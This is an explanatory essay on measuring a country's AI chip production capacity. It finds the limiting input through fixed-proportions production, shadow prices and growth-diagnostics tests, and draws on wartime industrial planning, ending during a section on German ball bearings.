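# Measuring national AI chip production capacity and finding the input that limits it

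## What an AI chip is made of and what national capacity can mean

An AI chip is a processor built to perform the enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in a neural network, many of them at the same time. Large AI models are trained and run on such chips. A country's AI chip production capacity is the largest number of advanced AI chips it can make in a given period, usually a year. Nobody publishes that number. Firms in several countries supply the parts, most keep their volumes secret, and many of the same factories also make silicon for phones and laptops. An estimate therefore has to start from the inputs, chiefly processor silicon, memory, and the production lines that join the two. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage currently limits output. It is the only input that would raise output if more of it were available.

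Officials who write export controls need the estimate to judge how much a ban on a tool or part would reduce the other side's chip output. It also matters for export licensing. According to the *AI chip components documentation* from the research group Epoch AI, recent US policy allows exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China only if the sales will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. Governments that subsidise chip factories need to know whether another factory would mean more AI chips or only more processor silicon without the memory to go with it. Arms-control planners can use the estimate too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips and track new ones.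 Inspectors could hardly tell that chips were missing unless they knew roughly how many the factories could have made.

### From design to server

Nvidia, an American company, designs Blackwell, the generation of chips that made up most of its AI sales by mid-2025. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), outside suppliers handle every phase of manufacturing, from wafer fabrication to the final test.

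Fabrication starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is 300 millimetres (12 inches) across in leading fabs. Machines project a circuit pattern onto the wafer with light, a step called lithography, then etch the pattern into the surface and deposit new material. They repeat this cycle layer by layer over months. Lithography machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) print the finest features in the fewest passes. Only ASML, of the Netherlands, sells them, and it is not allowed to ship them to China. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print features nearly as fine by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and costs more. TSMC, of Taiwan, makes Blackwell's processor silicon.

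The finished wafer is then cut into dies, which are single pieces of silicon. The share of dies that work is called the yield, and it falls as dies get bigger, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. A single logic die, the kind that does the computing, can measure at most about 850 square millimetres, according to an Epoch AI study of Huawei's chips. Blackwell gets around this limit by placing two large logic dies next to each other.

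Ordinary memory on a circuit board delivers data too slowly for the logic dies, so most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers make HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. They grind the DRAM wafers down to tens of microns and run copper connections vertically through the silicon. A Blackwell chip has eight of these stacks. Nvidia buys its memory from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron.

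Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and HBM stacks on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, which provides the thousands of short connections that the memory needs. TSMC's version of the process is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), so Blackwell depends on the same Taiwanese company for two separate steps. Packaging has its own yield, and one bad joint can ruin two good logic dies and eight good memory stacks. After testing, Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble the final products. Most Blackwell chips go into server racks that hold 72 each. In its production model, Epoch AI allows five months between the start of a wafer and the finished chip.

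China has a parallel chain. Huawei designs the Ascend series, the country's leading AI chips. SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), produces logic dies with DUV machines. CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, and the smaller XMC are only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Packaging is a relative strength, and China has large specialist firms such as JCET and Tongfu. Huawei also sells complete systems, including one that links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks. But the chain has relied heavily on imports. According to a teardown cited by Epoch AI, the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, contained logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

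### Wafers, dies, packages and computing power

Each stage has its own unit, and mixing them up often causes confusion. Fabs measure capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers they begin to process each month. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a database of the world's fabs that gives this figure in 8-inch equivalents. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so a modern fab that starts 40,000 12-inch wafers a month would appear there as 90,000. Multiplying that 90,000 by the number of dies that fit on a 12-inch wafer would overstate the fab's capacity by a factor of 2.25.

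A fab's process node does not determine what kind of chip it makes. The node is a label in nanometres, where smaller means denser circuits. According to the OECD, memory fabs hold most of the wafer capacity between 6 and 22 nanometres, a range that includes the 7-nanometre class on which SMIC makes AI chips. A country can therefore produce many wafers at a node that seems suitable, but few that could become logic dies. Partly for this reason, the OECD's *Chips, nodes and wafers* proposes classifying fabs by chip type as well as by technology and capacity.

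The word "chip" can mean either a die or a finished package. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped six million Blackwell processors through October 2025. He was counting dies, as Epoch AI points out, and the number of packages was three million. Nvidia has also changed which of the two it counts in its product names. It announced the rack for its next generation, Rubin, as the NVL144 and later renamed it the NVL72, with the same 72 packages inside. Comparing one country's die count with another's package count can produce an error of a factor of two, in addition to any uncertainty in the counts themselves.

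Even a correct count of packages says little about computing power. The usual remedy is to convert everything into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, uses this formula:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

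"8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, a level now common in both training and using AI models. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, performs about 0.26 times as many, so a million count as 260,000. A million TPUv7s therefore have almost nine times the computing power of a million Siyuan 590s.

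The conversion to H100-equivalents is inexact. Scher and colleagues define the unit by 16-bit arithmetic, at 989 trillion operations per second. Using 8-bit figures instead gives the same result for most chips, but not all, because halving the precision usually doubles the speed. The 0.26 for the Siyuan 590 is based on a reported 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Other reports give 345 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which would make the chip equal to 0.35 of an H100, about a third more. Public specifications for Chinese chips are so sparse that such discrepancies are hard to resolve from published sources alone.

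A more serious weakness is that H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same compute die, but one moves 1.6 terabytes per second to and from memory and the other moves 4. Both count as the same number of H100-equivalents, yet the slower version is much worse at generating a model's answer word by word, which requires constant reading from memory. Huawei appears to have built that version around a cheaper kind of memory because it could not get enough HBM. Counting in H100-equivalents therefore misses a common response to a shortage, which is to make a worse chip. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's lead over what Huawei could produce in 2026 with only Chinese HBM was nearly 200-fold in arithmetic but 71-fold in memory bandwidth.

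Software also affects how much a chip can produce. On one type of Nvidia rack, the analysis firm SemiAnalysis measured output per chip rising from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (word fragments) per second after a change to the program that serves the model. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so H100-equivalents probably overstate its chips' performance. Scher and colleagues accept the unit anyway because arithmetic speed matters more than any other single specification, though their draft treaty also caps the total memory of an unmonitored cluster. That seems a reasonable compromise, since H100-equivalents are good enough for comparing totals that differ by a factor of ten, though they are poor evidence for a difference of 30 percent.

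### Installed capacity, output and the mobilisation ceiling

The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* defines a plant's capacity as its "sustainable maximum output", the most it can keep producing on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough inputs to run the equipment in place. Assuming enough inputs is reasonable for a single plant but can mislead when measuring a whole supply chain. A logic fab's capacity figure assumes that the fab gets its own supplies, but it doesn't account for whether there is enough memory to package alongside the dies. A country can therefore make far fewer AI chips than any one plant's figure suggests, even if every figure is correct.

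Actual output is normally lower than installed capacity. American factories ran at 78.2 percent of capacity on average between 1972 and 2024, and manufacturing as a whole has gone above 90 percent only in wartime.

The mobilisation ceiling is the most AI chips a country could make if it turned all convertible capacity to producing them. The closest official statistic is "national emergency production", which the Census Bureau's *Survey of Plant Capacity* defines as the highest level of production a plant could expect to sustain for a year or more in a national emergency. The bureau still collects this figure alongside actual and full production, and the Defense Department uses the results to judge whether industry could meet demand in a crisis, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization FAQs*.

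The gap between full and emergency capacity varies by industry. In late 2005, leather-goods plants were running at 65 percent of full capacity and 42 percent of emergency capacity, which implies that they could have raised their maximum output by about half in an emergency. For petroleum and coal products the two rates were 76 and 73 percent, so an emergency could have added almost nothing. Fabs, like refineries, already run day and night, so extra shifts would add little. A country that wanted more AI chips quickly would have to take capacity from other products.

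A country may be able to divert a lot of capacity from other products. On the estimates that Epoch AI uses, HBM accounts for about 9 percent of CXMT's DRAM wafers in 2026, and the rest go into ordinary memory. But stacking requires equipment and skill that a plain DRAM line lacks, and a memory fab cannot simply switch to logic. OECD's *The chip landscape*, a December 2025 survey of the world's fabs, stresses that the scope for such substitution is limited. A mobilisation ceiling therefore depends on assumptions about what can be converted and how fast, so two analysts with identical data can disagree widely about it.

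A country's yearly production also differs from the stock of chips in its data centres, which has built up over several years. Epoch AI estimates that the main designers have sold about 20 million H100-equivalents since its records begin in 2022, more than 10 million of them in 2025. Half the stock was less than a year old, so a country that falls behind in production soon falls behind in stock too. Sales can also differ from production. In 2025 Cambricon made 127,673 units of all kinds and sold 117,436. Customers may then have chips for months before they have a data centre to put them in.

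Chipmakers can also stockpile parts, which matters especially for China. Chinese firms bought some 13 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls took effect around the start of 2025. Of the 1.5 million Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, about half a million depend on that stockpile or on smuggled memory. While such a stockpile lasts, a country can make more chips than its own industry could sustain, so a forecast that extends the trend will be wrong for the years after the stockpile runs out.

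### Whose capacity it is

There are at least three defensible ways to assign capacity to a country, and for the United States they give wildly different answers.

National capacity can mean what the fabs, memory plants and packaging lines within a country's borders can make, whoever owns them. On this measure, the United States is weak in AI chips. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, found that the fabrication and assembly of AI hardware are concentrated abroad, although some American plants have begun production with federal subsidies. This territorial measure suits inspectors, who visit buildings, and anyone planning for a blockade.

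National capacity can also mean what a country's firms design and own. Here the United States leads by a wide margin, since Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom do most of the world's AI chip design. A firm can design chips without owning the fabs that make them, as Nvidia does, though it designs more AI chips than any other company. A fab's owner can also be foreign. SK Hynix's DRAM fab in the Chinese city of Wuxi is Chinese by territory and South Korean by ownership. Because location and ownership can differ, OECD's *The Chip Landscape* (2025) maps fabs by both. The Ascend 910C is a Chinese product by design, even when its logic and memory come from Taiwan and South Korea.

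The remaining way is to count what a country can expect to receive from its allies. This measure best describes the American position in peacetime. Nvidia's supply chain lies mainly in Asia, and the company reports that it may place orders it cannot cancel, pay premiums, or put down deposits to reserve future capacity. These arrangements help secure supply while trade is open, but they would help much less in a war over Taiwan, when the American figure could drop towards what the country can produce on its own soil, perhaps within months. An allied estimate therefore means little unless its author states which allies they expect to keep delivering, and under what circumstances. The choice of measure matters less for China, because export controls have cut it off from most legal foreign supply, and what it can produce on its own territory is close to what it can count on once its stockpiles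 run out.

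## Why the scarcest input sets the ceiling, and when it does not

A chip design works like a recipe with fixed quantities. A package with room for two logic dies and eight HBM stacks needs all ten, and a third die would have nowhere to go. Economists describe this kind of production with the fixed-proportions, or Leontief, production function, named after the economist Wassily Leontief. For an AI chip it looks like this:

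Q = yield × min(dies ÷ dies per package, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per package, packaging slots)

Q is the number of working chips, a packaging slot is the capacity to assemble one package, and "min" means the smallest of the three numbers in the brackets. The yield covers only packaging, because the dies and stacks have already passed their own tests.

A hypothetical country has 1,000 logic dies, 2,400 HBM stacks and 400 packaging slots in a given month. Its chip uses two dies and eight stacks, and 80 percent of its packages work. The dies are enough for 500 packages, the stacks for 300 and the slots for 400. The country can therefore start 300 packages, and 240 of them will work. An estimate based only on the dies would be 400 working chips.

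This method, called limiting-factor analysis, calculates how many finished chips each input allows and takes the smallest number as the ceiling. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to find the quantities and to know when the amount of each input needed per chip can vary more than it seems.

### Slack and shadow prices

Linear programming, a branch of mathematics for finding the best plan under a set of limits, has precise terms for what is going on here. If n is the number of packages the country starts, the problem is to

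maximise 0.8n, subject to 2n ≤ 1,000 (dies), 8n ≤ 2,400 (memory) and n ≤ 400 (packaging)

The best n is 300, which uses all the memory but only 600 dies and 300 slots. The remaining 400 dies and 100 slots are slack.

The shadow price of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it. Another 80 HBM stacks would allow ten more packages, of which eight would work, so each stack has a shadow price of 0.1 chips. More dies or packaging slots would add nothing, so their shadow price is zero. Shadow prices only describe small changes from the present position, and the country could still make no chips at all without dies.

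Slack can make an export control ineffective. A ban that cut the country's die supply by a third would leave it with 667 dies, more than the 600 it uses, so its chip output would not fall. Cutting its memory supply by a third, however, would reduce output by 80 chips.

Every shadow price also holds only over a certain range, and linear programming software usually reports both the price and the range. JuMP's *Sensitivity analysis of a linear program*, a tutorial for one such tool, describes the range as how far a limit can move before a different solution becomes the best one. In the invented country, each extra memory stack adds 0.1 working chips until the supply reaches 3,200 stacks. That is enough memory for 400 packages, of which 320 work. The packaging lines are then full, so more stacks add nothing.

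At exactly 3,200 stacks, both memory and packaging bind. Losing a stack would reduce output by 0.1 chips, but gaining one would add none. Likewise, losing a packaging slot would reduce output by 0.8 chips, but gaining one would add none. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, from the manual of another optimisation program, handles such kinks by giving the input two shadow prices, one for a decrease and one for an increase. Output would rise only if both inputs increased, so neither is the single binding constraint. If the country expanded both together, it could reach 500 packages, or 400 working chips, before it ran out of dies.

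Real supply chains are probably near such a kink much of the time. A packaging company that expects enough memory for 300 packages has little reason to pay for 400 slots. A lot of slack suggests that something unexpected has happened, such as an export ban or a sudden jump in demand, or that a government has paid for more capacity than buyers wanted.

A higher yield can raise output without any more inputs. If the packaging yield rose from 80 to 90 percent, the country would make 270 working chips from the same 300 packages, and output would rise whichever input was binding. Yields earlier in the chain instead change the quantities inside the brackets. A better yield of logic dies would only add to the unused dies, while a better yield of HBM stacks would raise output.

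### Substitution

If the country redesigns its chip to use six HBM stacks instead of eight, the 2,400 stacks are enough for 400 packages, and output rises to 320 working chips, the same as if the country had found 800 more stacks. But each chip is worse, because the 1,920 stacks that end up in working chips are now spread over a third more processors. The redesign is worthwhile only if a six-stack chip does more than three quarters of the work of an eight-stack one. A count in H100-equivalents would show a gain of a third either way, because the logic dies are the same.

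When designers can choose between recipes, two inputs can have a positive shadow price at the same time. Suppose a six-stack chip does 90 percent of the work of the eight-stack original, and the memory supply has grown to 2,800 stacks. Making only eight-stack chips would give 280 working chips. Making only six-stack chips would fill the packaging lines and give 320, which do the work of 288 originals. The best plan is to start 200 packages of each kind, which would do the work of 304 originals and use every stack and every packaging slot. One more stack would then raise output by the equivalent of 0.04 original chips, and one more slot would raise it by 0.48. The country would shift its mix towards whichever design used less of the scarcer input.

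Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. It is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when the relative price of those inputs changes by 1 percent. If the elasticity is zero, the recipe is fixed. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function covers the cases in between. With equal weights on the three inputs, it is

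Q = yield × [(d^ρ + m^ρ + p^ρ) ÷ 3]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here d, m and p are the numbers of packages that the dies, memory and packaging allow (500, 300 and 400), and σ is the elasticity. As σ approaches zero, the formula turns into the Leontief function. When σ is 1 it becomes the geometric mean of the three numbers. For the invented country it gives these results:

| Elasticity (σ) | Working chips | Gain from 1% more memory | Gain from 1% more packaging | Gain from 1% more dies |
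|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 1.00% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 269 | 0.92% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 306 | 0.43% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 1 | 313 | 0.33% | 0.33% | 0.33% |

At an elasticity of 0.1, limiting-factor analysis still identifies the right input but underestimates output by about 11 percent. At 0.5, memory is still the most valuable input to add, but packaging is nearly as valuable, and a policy aimed at memory alone would achieve less than half of what the Leontief function predicts.

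The most realistic row depends partly on what counts as output. For packages of one finished design, the elasticity is practically zero. It is higher for AI chips in general, because a company can switch to a design with less memory or a cheaper kind, as Huawei did with one version of the Ascend 950. Wartime manufacturers made similar changes when metals ran short. The elasticity is higher still for computing power as a whole. But the smooth CES curve overstates how easily inputs can be substituted, because a designer has only a handful of workable designs to choose from and can't replace 1 percent of the memory with a few more dies.

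### Time and uncertainty

The binding constraint also depends on how far ahead one looks. Within a month, the invented country can use only the inputs it has, so memory limits output. Within a year or two, it might convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, after which packaging would limit output to 320 working chips. If it then added packaging lines, dies would limit output to 400. An analyst asked about the next five years should probably name whichever input takes longest to expand.

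Stockpiles have the opposite effect. If 800 of the 2,400 stacks had come from a warehouse that was now empty, the country would have only 1,600 the following month, enough for 160 working chips.

Whole economies can run into one constraint after another in the same way. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) give the example of the Dominican Republic in *Growth Diagnostics*, a paper on how to find what holds back a country's growth. Modest reforms there set off more than a decade of very fast growth, which ended with a banking crisis in 2002. They argue that as growth continued, the shadow prices of other constraints, including weak institutions, rose until one of them could become binding.

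So far the quantities have been exact, but for real countries they almost never are. Suppose each of the three figures could be off by up to 50 percent in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely and the errors independent. Memory then has a 67 percent chance of being the binding constraint, packaging 24 percent and dies 9 percent. Reporting only that memory binds would be wrong, since there is a one in three chance that it doesn't.

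Uncertainty also lowers expected output. Across all the possible values, the invented country makes 218 working chips on average, compared with 240 if every input takes its middle value. The average is lower because an unexpectedly low value for any input can reduce output, while an unexpectedly high one raises it only if there is enough of the other inputs to match. Limiting-factor analysis that uses a best guess for each input therefore tends to overestimate output, even if the guesses are unbiased. If a common cause leads an analyst to overestimate all three inputs by the same fraction, the total will be wrong but the analyst will still identify the right constraint.

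### Four tests from growth diagnostics

When an analyst can't measure the inputs well, the behaviour of buyers and producers may still show which one is scarce. Development economists have worked on this problem for whole countries, where the required amounts of each input aren't known. Hausmann and colleagues imagine a government that faces many distortions, such as high taxes or poor access to credit. Each distortion has a multiplier, which is the gain in welfare from reducing it slightly, ignoring any effect on the others. This multiplier is a shadow price in the same sense as before.

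The multipliers leave out interactions between reforms. For example, cutting a tariff on an intermediate good can make a country worse off if the final product stays protected. Nobody can list all the distortions or work out all their interactions, so the paper recommends targeting the distortions with the largest multipliers, where side effects are least likely to cancel the gain.

"Binding" has a looser meaning here than in the Leontief function because inputs to an economy can partly replace each other. Many inputs therefore have a positive shadow price, and the binding constraint is the one with the largest. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, point out that one can therefore judge a constraint only relative to the others.

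The four tests come from Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, which its authors call a "mindbook" because it suggests how to think about the problem and doesn't give step-by-step instructions. A constraint is likely to be binding if:

1. its shadow price is high;
2. output moves when the supply of the constrained input moves;
3. people go to trouble or expense to get round it;
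4. those who need the input least do better than those who need it most.

Brazil and El Salvador show why an input's price matters as well as its quantity. Both had low savings, low investment and little schooling, and both grew slowly despite large reforms in the 1990s. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that low savings limited growth only in Brazil, and that El Salvador's problem was a lack of investments worth making. Borrowing was expensive in Brazil, where the real overnight interest rate was above 30 percent in 1998 and foreign debt had reached 460 percent of exports. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks had more money than domestic borrowers wanted, so they were lending to companies in neighbouring countries. Returns to education also differed, and were near the top of the region in Brazil but below average in El Salvador.

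However, a market price is only a rough guide to a shadow price. A logic die may be expensive because it is costly to make, even when hundreds sit unused. And when a long-term contract fixes the price, a shortage may create a waiting list instead of raising the price.

Changes over time supported the same conclusion. Brazil's economy grew when foreign money was easy to get and slowed when it wasn't. In El Salvador, a large rise in money sent home by emigrants gave the country more to invest, but domestic savings fell by almost as much and total investment barely changed. In the invented country, 10 percent more memory would raise output by 10 percent, while 10 percent more dies would not raise it at all. This test is less reliable when inputs rise together, as they often do, because all of them will then seem to matter.

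The workaround test looks at which shortages people will go to extra expense to get around. A factory that buys its own diesel generators is probably short of reliable electricity, since generator power usually costs more than grid power. For the invented country, the equivalent would be smuggling in HBM or paying engineers to design the six-stack chip. A redesign to save dies would make no sense there, so seeing one would be a reason to doubt the figures.

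Hausmann used animals in the Sahara to explain the test of who does best. Of the few animals that thrive there, many are camels, which need little water, and very few are hippopotamuses, which suggests that water is the binding constraint. The economist Dani Rodrik took this as a warning against asking successful companies about their main problems, because the survivors may be the ones that don't need what is scarce. In *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, a World Bank blog post, Hahn objects that a camel would still worry about water, and that companies good at coping with complicated labour laws may still name those laws as their main obstacle. Hahn suggests separating the constraints on existing companies from those that stop new ones from appearing, though there is little data on company survival to do this with. The test itself doesn't depend on what survivors complain about,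 because it only compares who thrives. A harder problem is that camels differ from hippopotamuses in many ways besides how much water they need, and any of these could explain the pattern.

The authors of the mindbook combine such clues with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, according to Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, a review of these methods. In practice they rarely calculate the probabilities, but for the invented country it is easy to do. Start with the 67 percent chance that memory binds, and suppose that the price of HBM doubles. If an analyst thinks this would happen 80 percent of the time when memory binds and 20 percent of the time when it doesn't, the probability rises to 89 percent:

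(0.67 × 0.8) ÷ (0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.2) ≈ 0.89

### Criticisms of the tests

One objection to the tests is that they can fail when supply and demand are both missing. Lippolis reports this as one of Aghion and Durlauf's criticisms of the approach, which they question in *From Growth Theory to Policy Design*. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American foreign-aid agency that uses the tests to decide what its programmes should address, treats strong demand as part of the definition of scarcity. According to MCC's *Constraints Analysis*, low lending doesn't show that credit is scarce, because businesses may not want to borrow when the roads are bad. This avoids mistaking weak demand for a shortage, but it doesn't really answer the objection. A country with neither HBM nor logic dies might show no sign of an HBM shortage, because nobody there would have a use for the memory, yet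 it would run into one as soon as it started making dies.

Another criticism is that the method focuses on investment. Felipe and Usui, in *Rethinking the Growth Diagnostics Approach*, warn against applying it indiscriminately. As Lippolis describes their argument, faster growth in the short term may come from using investment more efficiently, without increasing the amount. The same criticism applies directly to chips, because the tests are designed to find a scarce input and could miss the 30 extra chips that the invented country would gain from a better packaging yield.

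The economist Francisco Rodriguez asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. The method's originators seem to have accepted his point in practice, since their own country reports often recommend working on several constraints at once. MCC's *Guidelines for the Constraints to Economic Growth Analysis* give 3.5 as the average number of constraints identified in its past studies, and countries that name more have to show that each one is binding. That average is hard to reconcile with a single bottleneck, but it is to be expected where inputs can partly replace each other.

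Dixit (2007), in *Evaluating Recipes for Development Success*, doubts that research on institutions can yield immediate, practical recommendations. He argues that a doctor needs to know how often each disease produces each symptom, and that economists should first establish the same for economies. A table of causes, prior probabilities and effects would then replace the decision tree that Hausmann and his co-authors use. Lippolis writes that they conceded the table would be better in theory but kept the tree because it is easier to follow. Dixit's point also applies to the calculation above, where the 80 and 20 percent are invented. Without a record of past shortages, an analyst studying real chip production would also have to guess these figures.

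Data can be a problem too. MCC notes that some factors, such as the returns to education, change so slowly that it is hard to see whether growth moves with them, and that figures such as shipping charges are often unavailable. Rodrik (2010), in *Diagnostics before Prescription*, accepts that the evidence will rarely be conclusive but argues that it can usually narrow a long list of possible explanations to a short one. When he leads a discussion of South Africa with senior World Bank economists each year, they quickly dismiss several of the usual explanations, such as poor infrastructure, and settle on a few others. Agreement in a classroom is weak evidence that the short list is right, but a short list is useful to someone deciding which inputs to measure carefully.

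The tests are weakest at predicting which input will limit production next, and Lippolis doubts that any method can do this for a whole economy. Prediction is easier for chips because the inputs and the amounts needed are known. In the invented country, spare capacity shows, long before any price moves, that packaging will limit output at 400 packages and dies at 500.

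## What studies of wartime industry found about limiting inputs

Wartime governments have had to work out what limits the output of whole economies. Many of their records are now open, so historians can compare the planners' estimates with what factories later made.

### The feasibility dispute of 1942

In January 1942, President Roosevelt set up the War Production Board to run the American war economy. Its chairman, Donald Nelson, created a small Planning Committee to spot problems about six months ahead. The economist Robert Nathan led the committee, and another economist, Simon Kuznets, ran its research.

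The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) record that Nathan brought a first estimate, based on national income, to the opening meeting. He estimated that the country could produce about $40 billion of munitions and war construction in 1942, out of an income of $105–110 billion, and about $60 billion in 1943, out of $125 billion. In December the plans for 1942 had totaled $35 billion, which was below his estimate, but by February new orders for ships, factories and aid to allies had raised them to $47 billion.

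An estimate of this kind can show that a programme is too big, but not which input will run out. In a longer study in March, Kuznets therefore also examined raw materials, factories and labour. A Hoover Institution review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a history of the dispute, summarises Kuznets's findings. He expected definite shortages of rubber, nickel, TNT and smokeless powder in 1942. The 1943 programme seemed impossible because copper, zinc and several other materials would fall short. Some machine tools were so scarce that their makers would need more than two years to deliver what the 1942 plans required, and the plans also needed more workers than the country had. When Kuznets had to make assumptions about national output, he generally chose ones that left more for the military, so his conclusion did not depend on pessimistic assumptions.

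Nathan also distinguished between goals that were feasible immediately, with an all-out effort, or only under ideal conditions. A mobilisation ceiling measures something close to the second category.

Kuznets repeated the analysis in August, and the committee sent it to Nelson in September. General Brehon Somervell, the army's chief supply officer, rejected it. He called the data unreliable and thought the gap between goals and probable output was too small to justify changing the whole programme. He would rather trust the president, Nelson and soldiers who knew something about production than a board of "economists and statisticians", and he wanted the report hidden from "the eyes of thoughtful men".

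Somervell was right that the figures were uncertain, but the gap was not small, and it appeared in both dollar estimates and materials data. In October Kuznets put feasible output for 1943 at $75 billion, compared with a goal of $97 billion, which consisted of about $92 billion of military requirements for the year plus the expected shortfall from 1942. Stacy May, the Board's director of statistics, pointed out that the supply of copper was 26 percent short of requirements and that of aluminium 14 percent short.

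Kuznets did not want to cut everything equally. If aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies were exempt from cuts, they would take $49 billion of the $75 billion. Everything else would have to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion, or by nearly half. On 13 October the Board resolved that the programme could not be achieved, and on 19 October Nelson asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff which parts could wait until 1944. The two sides then compromised, and according to HistoryNet, the military conceded that its goals should not be far above estimated maximum production. According to Lacey, the economists' findings also meant delaying the invasion of Europe from 1943 to 1944.

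The exact accuracy of the $75 billion figure is hard to determine. In a later War Production Board series, reproduced in *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996), munitions, war construction and new war factories total $79.8 billion in 1943. But the series also shows $66.1 billion for 1942, far more than the planners had thought possible, so it probably includes more than their figures did. If so, 1943 output by the planners' definition was below $79.8 billion and missed the original $97 billion goal by more than the series suggests.

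Steel was expected to be 11 percent short in the last quarter of 1942 but only 3 percent short on average over 18 months, so an annual balance would have hidden most of the problem. For aircraft, the planners did something close to limiting-factor analysis. Plants already under construction could build about 107,000 planes in 1943 and new ones perhaps 5,000 more, with machine tools and aluminium parts as the main limits. The official goal was 125,000, and planners were discussing a proposal to raise it to 131,000. May and a colleague also objected to counting planes and preferred to measure output by weight, because a heavy bomber uses far more material than a trainer. Analysts of AI chips have the same difficulty when they add up packages that differ widely in computing power.

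### Rationing steel, copper and aluminium

At first the government had tried to direct materials by ranking contracts. Manufacturers had to finish work rated A-1 before work rated A-2. But officials gave the top rating to almost everything, and contractors passed it on to their own suppliers, so an A-1 rating soon gave little assurance of getting metal. Because the ratings didn't specify quantities, officials could promise more steel than existed.

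The Controlled Materials Plan, which the Board announced in November 1942, replaced ranks with quantities. Landon-Lane and Rockoff describe how it worked:

1. Each "claimant agency", such as the War Department or the Navy, estimated how much steel, copper and aluminium its programme needed.
2. The Board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its programme to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
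4. Contractors passed allotment numbers, which were in effect ration tickets, to their subcontractors along with their orders.
5. The mills filled orders that carried a number and reported their shipments to the Board.

The plan began with seven claimant agencies and had fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943). It controlled only three metals, but its designers expected that limiting the scarcest inputs would also reduce demand for others. An agency that had to cancel tanks for lack of steel, for example, would also need fewer workers, engines and tyres.

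The figures for the last quarter of 1943 show the plan in operation:

| Metal | Supply | Requested by agencies | Allotted to agencies | Passed on to main contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon steel (million short tons) | 15.4 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Copper (million pounds) | 345 | 450 | 364 | 331 |
| Aluminium (million pounds) | 782 | 803 | 728 | 686 |

The agencies requested 31 percent more copper than was available, but the tickets they passed on covered 4 percent less than the supply. For aluminium, the unused share was 12 percent. Some agencies had exaggerated their needs because they expected a cut, and others no longer needed what they had requested. Landon-Lane and Rockoff infer that the tickets had little value and that the metals were therefore no longer very scarce. In linear programming terms, the copper and aluminium constraints had some slack and shadow prices near zero.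 The figures also show that what buyers say they need can be a poor measure of a shortage.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff show that the plan came too late to explain the rise in American munitions output from $31.6 billion in 1942 to $56.4 billion in 1943, which many historians have credited to it. The plan started on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, when monthly munitions output was already at 86 percent of its wartime peak. They tested the monthly figures for changes in trend and found that growth in total output sped up in January 1942 and slowed around the end of 1943, with no acceleration when the plan began. A separate regression estimated positive effects on most types of munitions, but too imprecisely to distinguish them from zero. In October 1942, Nathan had told his committee that the plan would have little influence on output in 1943, because metal allotted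 in one quarter takes months to become a finished weapon.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff think output grew mainly because companies rushed to take profitable contracts and their new factories took time to build. If they are right, construction time limited output more than the allocation of metal did. The committee's minutes partly support them. In October 1942, the Board said shortages of copper, steel and aluminium made the 1943 goals impossible. In November, Nathan blamed the current lag in munitions on poor scheduling, which left factories with too much of some components and too little of others, and not on a shortage of materials. Both statements could be true, since the Board was discussing the next year's goals and Nathan was discussing that month's output.

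The limiting input also changed over time. Steel was probably the tightest of the three metals for shipbuilders in 1943. By 1944 the Maritime Commission, which built cargo ships, had turned to faster vessels, and shortages of propulsion machinery and skilled people limited its output more than steel did.

### German ball bearings

Allied planners faced the opposite problem of finding an input whose loss would cripple Germany's war economy. In London, a group of American economists wrote reports on individual German plants to identify their most vulnerable points. The CIA's *Waging Economic Warfare* describes how they visited the most similar factories in Britain and studied each German plant's role in the wider economy.

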